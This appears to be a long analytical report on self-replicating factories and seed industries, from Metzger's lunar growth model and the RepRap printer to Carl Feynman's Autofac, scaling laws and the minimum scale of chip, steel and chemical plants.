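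The percentages for electronics are targets that Metzger and colleagues put into the spreadsheet, not figures derived from a list of the machines needed to make chips. They estimated the mass of later sets by multiplying the mass of the first, so a sixth-generation set weighs as much as the original, even though the industry by then makes everything that used to come from Earth. The spreadsheet calculates how fast such an industry would grow if each step worked, but doesn't show that the steps are possible. The size of real chip plants is a reason to doubt that they are.

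### Fast and slow growth

Metzger and colleagues report two main cases, both with two-year generations. In the fast case, the machines always work at full speed. Launches total 41 tonnes, and the industry ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. In the slow case, the machines work at half that rate on average. Launches total 12 tonnes, and the industry ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

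Slower manufacturing lowers the launched mass because most imports come early, when every new set still needs electronics and robots from Earth. The fast industry builds many sets during those years, so it imports 33 tonnes of parts after the first landing. The slow industry keeps its equipment near 100 tonnes until it can make everything locally, then grows without further imports. It needs only about 4 tonnes after the first landing, but takes about eight years longer to reach a given size. The pauses also leave time for experiments and for slow robots to finish assembling parts.

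Halving the rate reduces the final mass by a factor of about 256, largely because the loss compounds. If each of six building steps produced half as much, the final mass would be 64 times smaller. The remaining factor of about four probably comes from the fixed demands for laboratories and spacecraft, which take a much larger share of a small industry's output. Half the original rate is also the slowest at which the industry can still meet its goals in two-year generations.

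The slow case levels off near 100 tonnes, the mass of the NASA seed. Metzger and colleagues find this match significant, but it is weak support for either number because the NASA team did not calculate theirs.

If the lunar industry never made its own electronics, its imports would keep growing as it expanded. If electronics stayed at 5% of equipment mass, as in the first set, 40,000 tonnes of equipment would contain about 2,000 tonnes of electronics, nearly 50 times the total mass launched in the fast case. Chips alone would weigh much less, but their mass would also grow with the industry. Metzger and colleagues suggest slowing the whole industry down if local electronics fall behind the targets.

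Metzger's 2016 paper gives different figures for the fast case than the original paper. He writes that 42 tonnes of landed hardware could lead to 100,000 tonnes of equipment, and that this improves on launching everything by more than 20,000 to 1. The ratio of those two masses is only about 2,400 to 1. The original paper has 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots, so the 100,000 tonnes may be the number of robots with the wrong unit. On the original figures, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1.

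### Printing speed, sunlight and assembly

The most important number in the spreadsheet is the mass of the equipment divided by the rate at which it makes parts, which gives the replication time. The main cases assume that each printer makes 0.5 kg an hour. Metzger and colleagues call this a high estimate, since commercial printers at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At those speeds, each generation of equipment could take up to ten years to build the next, while machines failed and the wages of operators on Earth added up.

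Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, recalculated the output of the first set with a slower printing speed and less sunlight, both taken from the original paper. He also added a case in which a fifth of the parts fail inspection. Dividing 19.2 tonnes by his results gives the time needed to print the second-generation set:

| Change from the main case | Usable parts (tonnes a year) | Time to make the next set (years) |
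|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 0.8 |
| Printers make 0.1 kg an hour instead of 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Power for 40% of the time instead of 70% | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| One part in five fails inspection | 19.6 | 1.0 |
| All three | 2.24 | 8.6 |

None of the three changes is extreme, but with all three, machines that lasted less than 8.6 years would wear out before they had printed their replacements. The electricity used per kilogram of good parts would also rise from 16 to 101 kWh.

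Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each printer is one more machine to copy. With a very large number of printers, the other equipment hardly matters, and the replication time approaches the time a printer takes to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues call this the "specific reproduction". For a 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time, they give about three months, but the correct figure is 300/(0.1 × 0.7), or about 4,290 hours, which is nearly six months. They then multiply three months by the crudeness factor and get 7.5 months for the first copy, when the result should be about 15. The fast and slow cases don't depend on this figure, but the error makes slow printers appear to reproduce twice as fast as they would.

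Metzger and colleagues' preferred remedy is to combine printing with older methods, which they think could easily reach the equivalent of 1 kg an hour. The printers would make moulds, the industry would cast most parts in aluminium or iron, and the robots would grind and polish them. Casting suits an industry that needs thousands of identical parts, but the equipment list contains no foundry.

If sunlight powers the machines for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size. The output of each generation falls by a factor of only 1.75, but this compounds to almost 29 over six steps. Metzger and colleagues get the 70% figure by placing the solar cells on polar peaks. These sites are few and small, so an industry that outgrew them would move towards 40% unless it had storage or nuclear power.

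The speed of assembly mainly affects the mass of imports. If assembly takes three times as long, the industry needs more robots during the years when they still come from Earth, and the launched mass roughly doubles, to 83 tonnes. If assembly takes a third of the time, the total falls to about 12 tonnes, even at full manufacturing speed. With the slower assembly, extending the build-up by six to eight years would keep the launched mass at or below the original figure.

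### Costs and forecasts

Metzger and colleagues priced only the launch to low Earth orbit, leaving out development and operators' wages. Landing 1 kg near a lunar pole requires launching about 4 kg to orbit. At $10,000 per kilogram launched, a 12-tonne seed would cost about $0.5 billion and a 100-tonne seed $4 billion. At the prices SpaceX then expected for a new rocket, 12 tonnes would cost roughly $70 million to $115 million. At Ellery's price of $2 million per kilogram delivered to the lunar surface, 12 tonnes would cost $24 billion. The choice of price therefore affects the total more than the choice between 12 and 100 tonnes.

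The industry might recover some of its cost early, because its first chemical plants make more fuel and other fluids than it needs. Metzger and colleagues assume that an outpost or transport companies would use the surplus. In a later analysis, described in Space Settlement Progress' *Lunar-derived propellant fueling a cislunar economy may be competitive with Earth*, Metzger found that lunar fuel can compete with fuel from Earth if the equipment delivers at least 35 times its own mass in fuel. He estimated that one method of extracting ice would deliver more than 400 times. However, no one has yet shown that ice mining is reliable enough, and fuel is much easier to make than machines.

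Metzger and colleagues rated robot autonomy on a scale by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared robots with animals. A lizard-level robot recognises objects by what they are for, a mouse-level robot learns from success and failure, and a monkey-level robot keeps a mental model of the world. Moravec expected these levels in 2020, 2030 and 2040, followed by human-level reasoning in 2050. Metzger and colleagues write that the build-up needs only the mouse level, although their table puts the sixth generation at the monkey level.

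AI has not developed in that order. Large language models can already reason about abstract problems, which Moravec put last, while robots still struggle with ordinary repairs. This is why Metzger wanted astronauts beside the machines. He warned in 2016 that without them, the replacement for a broken robot might fail for the same reason, and the original model "may prove far too simplistic".

Turyshev's survey shows that robotic repair in space was still limited in 2026. Operators on the ground use Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, to replace batteries weighing about 100 kg. In a test on Earth, three robots assembled a structure about a metre across from repeated units in about 100 hours of operation over several weeks. In both cases, engineers had designed the parts for robots to handle. Turyshev knows of no demonstration in which robots took apart and rebuilt worn machines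 entirely without human help.

The delay in radio signals also limits remote work. Metzger and colleagues suggest that an operator could work in a virtual copy of the site while the robot on the Moon imitates the result. Turyshev calculates that, with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, an operator can stably control only movements slower than about one cycle every 20 seconds. The robot must therefore control contact forces and avoid collisions by itself, even if a person chooses the task. This is compatible with the virtual-copy scheme, but teleoperated robots need a good deal of autonomy from the start.

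Printing has advanced more on Earth than in space. Industrial machines that print with welding wire deposit several kilograms of metal an hour, well above the 0.5 kg an hour in the main cases, but the parts are rough and need machining. The European Space Agency has a 180 kg metal printer on the space station, about as heavy as one of the small printers in the first lunar set. According to Turyshev, the agency retrieved its fourth metal sample in July 2026. The lunar printer is supposed to make about 3 tonnes of parts a year.

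### Later designs and plans

Other designers have borrowed the idea of an incomplete start. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a small spacecraft that could copy 70% of itself and would carry the chips and other complex electronics for its copies, so the supplies on board limit how many it can make. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) starts from Metzger's equipment list and aims for a seed of 8 tonnes, with no later supplies or instructions from Earth. The seed carries enough parts for a limited number of advanced robots, while crude trucks, diggers and crushers made from asteroid material do most of the work. The design doesn't need locally made chips because its goal is to build the frame of one space station, not an industry that keeps growing.

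Turyshev's own example of a local factory makes 100 tonnes of products a year with 100 tonnes of process equipment and 23 tonnes of power and cooling equipment. It still imports 10 tonnes of materials and 5 tonnes of support supplies a year. Each tonne of equipment makes about 0.8 tonnes of products a year, a quarter of the rate in Metzger's first set. At Turyshev's ratio, a factory with the same output as that set would weigh about 30 tonnes. His figures are also design assumptions, but they allow for machines that work only half the time.

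SpaceX's current plan resembles the early generations. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, reports that the company intends to make AI satellites on the Moon from local materials and send the chips from Earth. The materials would include aluminium, titanium and silicon from the soil, according to Fortune (2026). Because the satellites contain chips, the factory would have to import more chips to sell more satellites, even if the factory itself stopped growing. That could still be profitable, since chips are light and valuable, but it would not lead to full closure. SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for computing in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technology, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

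Osmonbekov reports that NASA has selected eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to deliver equipment to the Moon. The full $10 billion would land 5 tonnes at Ellery's price, which is less than Metzger's first set, or 50 tonnes at a tenth of that price, which is enough for the fast case. But NASA wants the deliveries for a base where astronauts can live, and plans to build up power, transport and communications there between 2029 and 2032.

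A larger industry would eventually need more ice than the Moon has. Metzger and colleagues rely on polar ice for hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, and their six generations produce about 50,000 tonnes of fluids in the fast case. Rabie (2026) reports in *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years* that scientists estimate the Moon has about 600 million tonnes of ice. The build-up would use only a tiny fraction of that. But Metzger and colleagues expect the industry to triple every year afterwards, and at that rate it would use up the ice in about nine years if all the fluids came from ice and none were recycled. They recognise that the ice is limited and want to move most of the industry to the asteroid belt as soon as possible.

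## Small machines that copy themselves from supplied parts

The seed factories described so far are designs that no one has built. Researchers have built much smaller machines that copy themselves, but only by supplying the parts that are hard to make. Such a machine proves less when the supplied parts are more finished.

### Robots that assemble ready-made modules

The simplest examples have no motors. In the 1950s Lionel and Roger Penrose designed wooden blocks with interlocking edges, which join in a set pattern when someone shakes the surface under them (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, *RepRap*, 2011).

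Later self-copying machines were robots. In 2002, students at Johns Hopkins University built remote-controlled LEGO robots, according to Freitas and Merkle. Suthakorn, who worked there under Gregory Chirikjian, then built a robot that needed no operator from four finished units: a controller, two treads and a gripper with sensors. The robot followed painted lines across a 2 by 3 m surface, picked up each unit from a known place and pushed it onto the new robot's controller. Making a copy took 135 seconds, and Freitas and Merkle report that the copies could make further copies.

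*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues, 2005) presents robots from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University that copy themselves using cubes about 10 cm wide. Each cube contains a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for copying, according to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). A stack of cubes bends over, puts its top cube on the table and adds more from "feeding stations" that the experimenters refill. The new stack helps by standing itself up. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that a robot of four cubes copies itself in two and a half minutes. The cubes draw their power from the table.

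*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University, where Lipson had moved, describes a robot made of magnetic modules. Each module has two motors, a battery and a microcontroller. A robot of five modules collected five loose ones, which folded into a second robot and broke away. A robot of three modules did the same. The loose modules were scattered rather than placed at feeding stations, but a person steered the robot to each one and judged by eye whether the magnets had joined. Each robot succeeded once, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether a copy can make another copy.

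All these robots have a closure of zero, because they assemble parts but don't make any. Their copying times of two or three minutes therefore cannot be used to estimate how fast an industry could grow.

Assembly gets harder as the parts get simpler. In 2002 Matt Moses built a machine from 16 kinds of snap-together part, but Jones and colleagues report that it was not stiff enough to finish a copy without help. Lee and Chirikjian also built a prototype from less complex parts, to find out where the hardware fails (*Robotic self-replication*, 2007). In 2022 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology returned to more finished parts, with a system made from five kinds of component, including powered joints and grippers. It can build larger versions of itself, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robots Assemble*.

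### The RepRap printer

Conversely, the RepRap printer makes parts but cannot assemble them. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, planned it that way because machines make accurate parts tirelessly but "fumble at manipulative tasks that would not tax a small child". People would assemble the copies, and in return the printer would make them useful things.

The first copy was running by 29 May 2008. Its parent had printed all its plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy printed for itself in about 20 minutes. The builders bought the motors, electronics, steel rods, belts, fasteners and the heated nozzle. The second version weighed 7 kg, and its materials cost about €350 at retail prices.

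Jones and colleagues report that the printer makes 48% of its own parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners are 73% of all the parts, so including them lowers the printed share to 13%. The printed share by mass is also small. The second version's printed parts have a volume of 1.1 litres and would weigh about 1.4 kg, a fifth of the machine's mass, even if they were solid plastic.

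Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, thought a redesign could raise the 48% to 67%, and three new tool heads, for resin, metal and flexible plastic, might raise it to 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cable, the heating element and some electronics. The RepRap project's website gives a figure of 70% and says future versions will make their own circuits but not their chips. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* calls the RepRap "about a quarter" of a self-replicating machine, because it makes half its parts and making parts is half the problem.

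The number of RepRaps and machines based on the design grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling every three months. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many were made by other RepRaps, because companies also sold laser-cut versions. Growth depended on people wanting a printer, buying the other parts and assembling it, rather than on printing speed, since a RepRap can print a set of its own parts in about two and a half days.

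Few owners used their printers to make more printers. Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016) puts the share at "an infinitesimal percentage" and explains that a mass-produced printer costs much less. The copies a machine makes of itself still have to compete on price with those made by a specialised factory.

| Machine | Supplied parts | What the machine does | Control | Time per copy |
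|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO robot (2003) | Four finished units | Fetches and joins them | Automatic | 135 seconds |
| Cornell cubes (2005) | Complete robotic cubes | Stacks them | Automatic | 2.5 minutes |
| RepRap, second version | Plastic, motors, electronics, rods, fasteners | Prints plastic parts | Automatic printing, assembly by people | About 2.5 days, plus assembly |
| Columbia modules (2026) | Complete robotic modules | Collects, folds and releases them | Human operator | – |

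### Carl Feynman's Autofac

The 50 kg workshop in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* would make and assemble its own parts. Carl Feynman calls it the Autofac, after the machines in an early story on the subject. Inside a metal shed about a metre on each side, a two-armed robot 30 cm tall works at a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a press and a hardening oven. Attachments make ball bearings, wind motors and roll screw threads. All the tools are about a fifth of normal size.

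An AI model in a data centre runs the workshop over a wireless link. It chooses each task and handles problems, while ordinary software does the arithmetic, tracks the plan and plots each cutting tool's path. To make a copy, the Autofac takes in 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other supplies. It builds a second shed against its own and fills it over about a month. About 10 kg becomes scrap metal and used lubricant.

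By weight, the supplies are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. Feynman got these shares by scaling down the materials used by the whole American economy, not by listing the parts of an Autofac. One reader objected that American figures understate what a self-sufficient industry needs, because the United States imports much of its electronics from Asia.

Bowyer and Feynman chose different ways to shape parts. Bowyer's team rejected cutting metal because the cutting forces require heavy cast bases, which would be hard for a small machine to make. Feynman rejected printing with metal powder because the powder costs more than most of the parts that could be made from it, and printing cannot produce good ball bearings. He avoids the problem of making heavy bases by having the castings supplied.

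### The five-week estimate

Feynman starts with the time a human machinist would need to build another machine shop. He takes the price of all the machines in a shop, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages. This gives about a year of work, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then adjusts the figure for the Autofac:

52 weeks × 1/5 (smaller size) × 1/4 (continuous work) × 2 (clumsiness) = 5.2 weeks

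The price of a machine also includes transport, marketing and profit, so the method overstates the labour in this respect. But machine-tool factories use specialised equipment that saves labour, so a general workshop would need more hours to make the same parts. Feynman included several specialised tools for this reason and admits he may have forgotten some.

The factor for clumsiness is a guess, and the copying time depends heavily on it. If the robot took ten times as long as a machinist instead of twice as long, each copy would take 26 weeks. Wear has much less effect on growth. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out. If each made exactly seven, the number of Autofacs would grow by a factor of 1.99 per cycle instead of 2.

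### A billion workshops

Feynman imagines putting one Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. After a year there would be a thousand, and after two more years a billion. Reaching a billion takes 30 doublings, which at the estimated 5.2 weeks each is 156 weeks, or three years. At 26 weeks per copy, it would take 15 years.

A billion Autofacs would need about 55 million tonnes of steel, which the world's steelworks make in about eleven days. The million tonnes of imported parts would be harder to supply, because they include a billion sets of cameras, processors and motor controllers.

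Electricity is a bigger problem. At 3 kW each, a billion Autofacs would draw 3 terawatts, or about 26,000 terawatt-hours a year. The world generates roughly 31,000. The Autofac total excludes electricity for the steelworks and for the data centres that run the AI.

Feynman wants to use wind power on 400,000 square kilometres of the island. The planned Autofacs would need 7.5 W from each square metre, but large wind farms average roughly 1 to 3 W, so the land could power only 130 to 400 million of them. That is only one to three doublings short of the plan, but building the turbines would also slow every doubling.

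A common 2 MW turbine weighs about 250 tonnes with its tower and produces about 0.7 MW on average. An Autofac's share of such a turbine would weigh about 1.1 tonnes, more than 20 times as much as the Autofac itself. If the turbine took as much work per kilogram as the Autofac, each Autofac would need two years to make its share. Most of a turbine is simpler than a lathe, but even at a tenth of the work per kilogram, making the share would add 11 weeks to each copy and stretch the 30 doublings from three years to more than nine.

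Feynman had hoped that giant windmills would help, because he thought their output rose with the fifth power of height. He accepted a reader's correction that the exponent is 2 + 3/7, or about 2.4. Output depends on the area swept by the blades, which rises with the square of height, and on the cube of wind speed, which rises with about the seventh root of height. The material needed rises with nearly the cube of height, so larger turbines save little or no steel.

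### Objections from readers

Several of the objections concern cutting tools and materials. Modern shops cut steel with carbide tools, which wear out and which the Autofac cannot make. Feynman answers that machinists used to cut steel with steel. The workshop can shape a cutter from soft steel, harden it in the oven, and later soften, sharpen and harden it again. Readers pointed out that high-speed steel, the best kind for this, contains uncommon metals and is hard to work with, while simpler tool steels wear faster. So the Autofac could probably make usable cutters, but it would spend more time replacing them.

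Feynman thinks that roughly six alloys and four sizes of screw would be enough, though performance would suffer somewhat. His list of alloys shows how easy it is to miss something. He wanted a neodymium alloy for the motor cores, but a reader explained that such alloys are for permanent magnets. Motor cores are stacks of thin, insulated steel plates, which factories stamp out in large numbers. Cutting each plate on a small mill would take far too long. Feynman agreed and pointed to his rolling machine, which can make the sheet but not stamp out the plates.

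Another reader asked whether each copy would be less accurate than the last. Feynman replied that toolmakers solved this problem between about 1750 and 1840, when they learned to make accurate tools with less accurate ones. One method is lapping, which means rubbing surfaces together with abrasive powder until they fit. The question made him realise he had left the powder off his list of supplies. The RepRap supports his answer, since the first copy worked as well as its parent. But people adjusted that copy with bought measuring instruments, and the Autofac would have to make such adjustments itself.

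The plan for the Autofacs doesn't include making electronics. One reader suggested 1980s-level chips, but even those need about two dozen very pure chemicals, so the Autofacs would have to build a chemical industry first.

The most detailed objection came from a reader whose former employer had spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its machining. The robotic cells often ran for six hours without help, but operators still changed cutting tools once or twice a shift and then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions right. Sometimes they had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The cells were still more productive than manual work. The reader estimated that a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers, and that making the remaining inputs would take far more.

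Feynman believes a two-armed robot could do everything on the operators' list. Each software fault would need fixing only once for all the workshops. The difficulty is new problems that need a person, which must become rarer in each workshop faster than the number of workshops rises. Feynman calls this "a hope and only a hope".

Feynman thinks AI below human level could run the workshops. One reader considered the plan infeasible unless the AI is near or above human level, and another doubted that language models could break a job into steps and tell when each was finished. AI agents now routinely do both in software. An Autofac would also have to detect loose clamps and dirty parts, and experience at the factory suggests that such small faults cause most interruptions.

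### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

A workshop one fifth as long copies itself in one fifth of the time because its tools travel shorter distances at the same speed. It removes 1/25 as much metal per hour but has 1/125 as much mass to copy. In general, copying time is proportional to length, and therefore to the cube root of mass, which Freitas and Merkle call a one-third power law.

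Copying time is proportional to size, and Feynman uses this to answer a reader who proposed a system a thousand times larger. Ships could easily carry such a system to Baffin Island, and it could include carbide tools and a lubricant factory. Feynman compares the Autofac with a full-size robotic machine shop that weighs 6,250 kg and copies itself in 25 weeks. After one year there are 1,000 Autofacs, weighing 50 tonnes, and four machine shops, weighing 25 tonnes. After two years there are 50,000 tonnes of Autofacs and 100 tonnes of machine shops. This faster growth lets him accept crude and wasteful methods, provided the products are worth more than the supplies. He would do most of the copying at the smallest scale and build larger machines at the end.

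His comparison assumes that everything shrinks equally well, though he notes some exceptions. Electric motors have to be proportionally larger. A small oven loses heat faster because it has more surface for its volume. A steelworks has a minimum size, so many Autofacs would have to share one. Feynman stopped at a cubic metre because anything smaller would require watchmakers' techniques.

The physicist Richard Feynman met similar limits in 1959, when he proposed a machine shop that builds a copy a quarter of its size, which builds a smaller one, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote his warning that each step must restore the precision lost in the one before, for instance by lapping the screws that guide the tools. At very small sizes, parts also stick together. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 9)* adds that the motors would probably have to be electrostatic instead of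 magnetic, and that heat spreads too quickly to melt metal precisely where needed.

A working model car that the Japanese company Nippondenso built in 1994 shows how hard small machines can be to lubricate and assemble. It was 4.8 mm long and had 24 parts. A tiny drop of lubricant on its wheel bearings made it seize up, because oil is too thick for a machine of that size. Technicians put each car together by hand, at a higher cost than a full-size luxury car.

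### Mass and copying time

Freitas and Merkle compared mass with copying time for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some only proposed. Their trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kg this gives 53 minutes, which is realistic. They write that the large artificial designs "lie close to" the line, but the differences are considerable:

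| Design | Mass (kg) | Time on the line | Time in the design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's robot | 20 | 14 months | 4.6 months | 3 times faster |
| Autofac | 50 | 18 months | 5 weeks | 15 times faster |
| NASA factory | 100,000 | 10 years | 1 year | 10 times faster |
| Freitas's probe | 443,000 | 15 years | 54 years | 4 times slower |

A tenfold difference in copying time looks small on a chart that spans nearly 20 powers of ten in mass, but it would make a millionfold expansion of an industry take 200 years instead of 20. We can't tell from the line which is right, because it describes living things, and the times in the table are designers' targets or estimates. The LEGO robot's copying time of 135 seconds is far below the nearly seven months that the line would give for a mass of 1 kg. Freitas and Merkle explain that copying time also depends on how many parts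 a machine has, how finished those parts are and how much of the control happens elsewhere.

They also point out that timescales grow with the one-quarter power of mass in living things, but with the one-third power in machines such as engines. If workshops scaled like living things, shrinking one to a fifth of its length would make it copy itself 3.3 times as fast, instead of five times. The Autofac would then need nearly eight weeks per copy, and billionfold growth would take four and a half years.

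From these figures, Freitas and Merkle conclude that large self-copying machines are a poor investment. A millionfold expansion would take 2 to 20 years, during which the owners would pay skilled operators and sell nothing, and the factory might be obsolete by the end. Capable AI would remove most of the operators' wages, but the owners would still have to wait. The Autofac avoids part of the problem because it can make custom metal parts for sale whenever it isn't copying itself.

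### Biological and molecular limits

Living things show that complicated objects can copy themselves much faster than any factory. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses them to estimate how fast robots might eventually double in number. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Forethought gives more weight to the animals because they have brains and can act on what they sense, as machines that rebuild an economy would have to. It concludes that days or weeks are a reasonable limit for the doubling time.

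Rats prove that physics allows a complex, mobile object to have a doubling time of six weeks. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made from air, water and minerals, so it too grows from supplied materials. It also can't make steel or a motor. Rats therefore don't show whether machines that can make everything in a modern economy could copy themselves as quickly.

Molecular machines, which would build things atom by atom, might be faster still. *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* proposes one that copies itself in about 28 hours. Sixty doublings, enough to produce objects of visible size, would take 69 days. Freitas and Merkle consider copying times of about 1,000 seconds and say this would allow a millionfold expansion in two and a half days, but that is about twenty doublings, which would take less than six hours at that speed. Their own design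 for a molecular assembler is much slower. It has about the mass of a bacterium, but they say it would have to copy itself at least 1,000 times faster to match living things, which implies a copying time of seven weeks or more.

Energy may set a firmer limit than size. The forum user lorentz manifold argues that tiny machines could grow quickly on plants and other biomass, but would slow down once they had to spend about 100 megajoules per kilogram extracting materials from rock. At that rate, an Autofac drawing 3 kW would need 19 days just to draw the energy for 50 kg of material. To double in 1,000 seconds, a machine would need 100 kW per kilogram, about 1,700 times the Autofac's power per kilogram. Freitas and Merkle calculate that their assembler would use even more energy, 3,800 to 15,000 megajoules per kilogram.

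## The smallest workable plants for chips, metals and chemicals

The Autofac and the RepRap depend on steel, chemicals and electronics from very large plants. A seed that made these itself would need much smaller plants, which usually cost more per tonne of output.

Minimum efficient scale is large in some industries partly because they rely on indivisible equipment. The most advanced chip plants, for example, print their patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. BCG, a consultancy, puts the price of one EUV machine at over $150 million, and of the next model at about twice that. A plant that needs only a tenth of a machine's capacity still has to buy the whole machine.

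### The 0.6 rule

Equipment that comes in any size also gets cheaper per unit of capacity as it grows. Engineers often estimate the cost C of a plant with capacity X from the cost C0 of a similar plant with capacity X0:

C = C0 × (X/X0)^0.6

*Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (Metzger, 2023) assumes that the cost of a lunar fuel plant scales with its capacity to the power of 0.6. It credits this rule to Haldi and Whitcomb, who derived it from industry data. Under the rule, a plant with a hundredth of the capacity costs about a sixteenth as much (0.01^0.6), so it needs about six times as much capital per unit of output. If every plant in a seed followed the rule and were scaled down this much, the seed would take about six times as long as a full-size one to produce equipment worth as much as itself.

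The exponent comes partly from geometry. *Why Big Always Wins*, by Jones of Dow Chemical, demonstrates this with folded paper cups. A sheet with four times the area makes a cup that holds eight times as much, so the paper needed rises with the two-thirds power of the volume. Jones argues that the same holds for tanks and pipes. However, high-pressure vessels need thicker walls as they get wider, so enlarging them saves less material. Other equipment has other exponents, and a plant's overall exponent is an average weighted by cost. The overall exponent is 0.64 in an example from Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (2000).

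The result is sensitive to the exponent. At 0.8, a plant with a hundredth of the capacity needs only 2.5 times as much capital per unit. *Capital Cost Scaling Methodology* (Zoelle and Kuehn, 2019), a guide for the US Department of Energy, warns that prices can jump at certain equipment sizes and advises care when two plants differ greatly in size. A seed's plants might be hundreds of times smaller than existing ones, so the rule gives only a rough estimate of their cost.

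Carl Feynman argues that smaller machines copy themselves faster. His argument applies to machine tools such as lathes, but not to chemical plants, where even a small tank needs its own valves, sensors and welds.

### Many small units instead of one large plant

The cost of small plants falls as a factory makes thousands of identical ones. *Small Modular Infrastructure*, by Klaus Lackner, who co-designed the desert colony, and colleagues at Columbia University, argues that these savings generally match the capital saved by building large plants. It also argues that large units are cheaper to run mainly because they need fewer workers, an advantage that automation removes. *An Optimal Multiple Stopping Approach to Infrastructure Investment Decisions* (2015) reports supporting data from four ways of generating electricity, in which the size of a unit had no significant effect on its operating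 cost once labour costs were excluded.

Jones doubts that mass-producing small units can beat building large ones when a plant has to move or hold a lot of material. Carmakers build millions of pickup trucks, but mines still buy giant trucks that each do the work of at least 125 pickups. He accepts mass production where the market or the supply of raw material is too small for a large plant, as would be the case for a seed.

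Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*, estimate that the first unit of a plant that turns sewage sludge or manure into oil would cost about $1.7 million and make 10 barrels a day. The 1,500th unit would cost $158,000 if the cost fell by 20% each time the number of units doubled, or $547,000 if it fell by 10%. They call the estimates highly uncertain because they scaled the equipment down so far.

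Even with the faster learning, all 1,500 units would cost about $350 million, while a single plant with the same total output would cost about $134 million under the 0.6 rule. A new unit would match the large plant's cost per barrel only after about 8,800 had been built. An industry that keeps doubling would soon pass that number, but the budget for a seed has to cover the expensive early units.

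### Steel, aluminium, solar cells and machine tools

Steelmakers have made their plants smaller mostly by leaving out ironmaking. An integrated works makes iron from ore in blast furnaces and then turns it into steel. The Formosa Ha Tinh works in Vietnam cost about $11 billion for 7 million tonnes a year, or $1,600 per tonne of yearly capacity. A mini-mill melts scrap in an electric furnace instead. Nucor, an American steelmaker, spent about $250 million on a small one in Missouri that makes around 320,000 tonnes of reinforcing bars a year, or roughly $800 per tonne of capacity. An integrated works of that size would cost $1.7 billion under the 0.6 rule.

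A seed can make steel cheaply if it has scrap, but scrap comes from an existing economy. Plants that make iron from ore can also be fairly small. Some in India use coal in rotary kilns to turn ore into 50 to 100 tonnes of iron a day, although the iron still has to be melted and refined.

Aluminium production is easier to scale down because a smelter is a long row of similar cells. Alba's sixth production line in Bahrain cost about $3 billion, including a power station, for 540,000 tonnes a year. One modern cell makes about 3 tonnes a day and draws 1.7 MW, so a seed could start with a single cell. Its proportional share of Alba's cost would be about $6 million, but one cell still needs a power supply, a crane and exhaust-cleaning equipment, which a smelter shares among hundreds of cells. Much smaller cells also work, but they lose more heat. Early aluminium plants used at least 20 kWh per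 kilogram, compared with about 14 today. The seed would also need purified aluminium oxide, which usually comes from refineries even larger than the smelters.

First Solar's factory in Alabama cost $1.1 billion and can make 3.5 GW of solar panels a year. In the early 2000s, solar-cell factories commonly made only 10 to 50 MW a year, so small ones are workable. The 0.6 rule gives about $70 million for a factory with a hundredth of the Alabama factory's capacity, or $2 per watt of yearly output instead of $0.31. First Solar's panels contain tellurium, a rare element, while silicon panels need very pure silicon from another large plant.

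Machine tools can be made at a smaller scale than any of these other products. A workshop with about ten computer-controlled machines costs perhaps $1 million to $3 million and can make most of the metal parts of another machine. A factory that assembles a thousand or more machines a year costs on the order of $100 million. Both normally buy their castings, bearings, electronics and precision gears, which are already in short supply for robots.

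### Chip plants at full size

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion cost of its proposed Texas plant, according to Downing (2026), *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. The term "2nm" names a generation of chips, not the size of any part. The plant's price is typical for the United States, since TSMC is spending $65 billion on its first three plants in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan.

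Construction there reportedly costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan (TrendForce, *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet*, 2026). If everything in the Texas plan except the tools were construction, and construction cost a quarter as much, the plant would still cost about $16 billion. SpaceX and Tesla plan to spend a similar amount, $16.8 billion, on the first stage of their own Texas plant, Terafab (Evertiq, *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant*, 2026).

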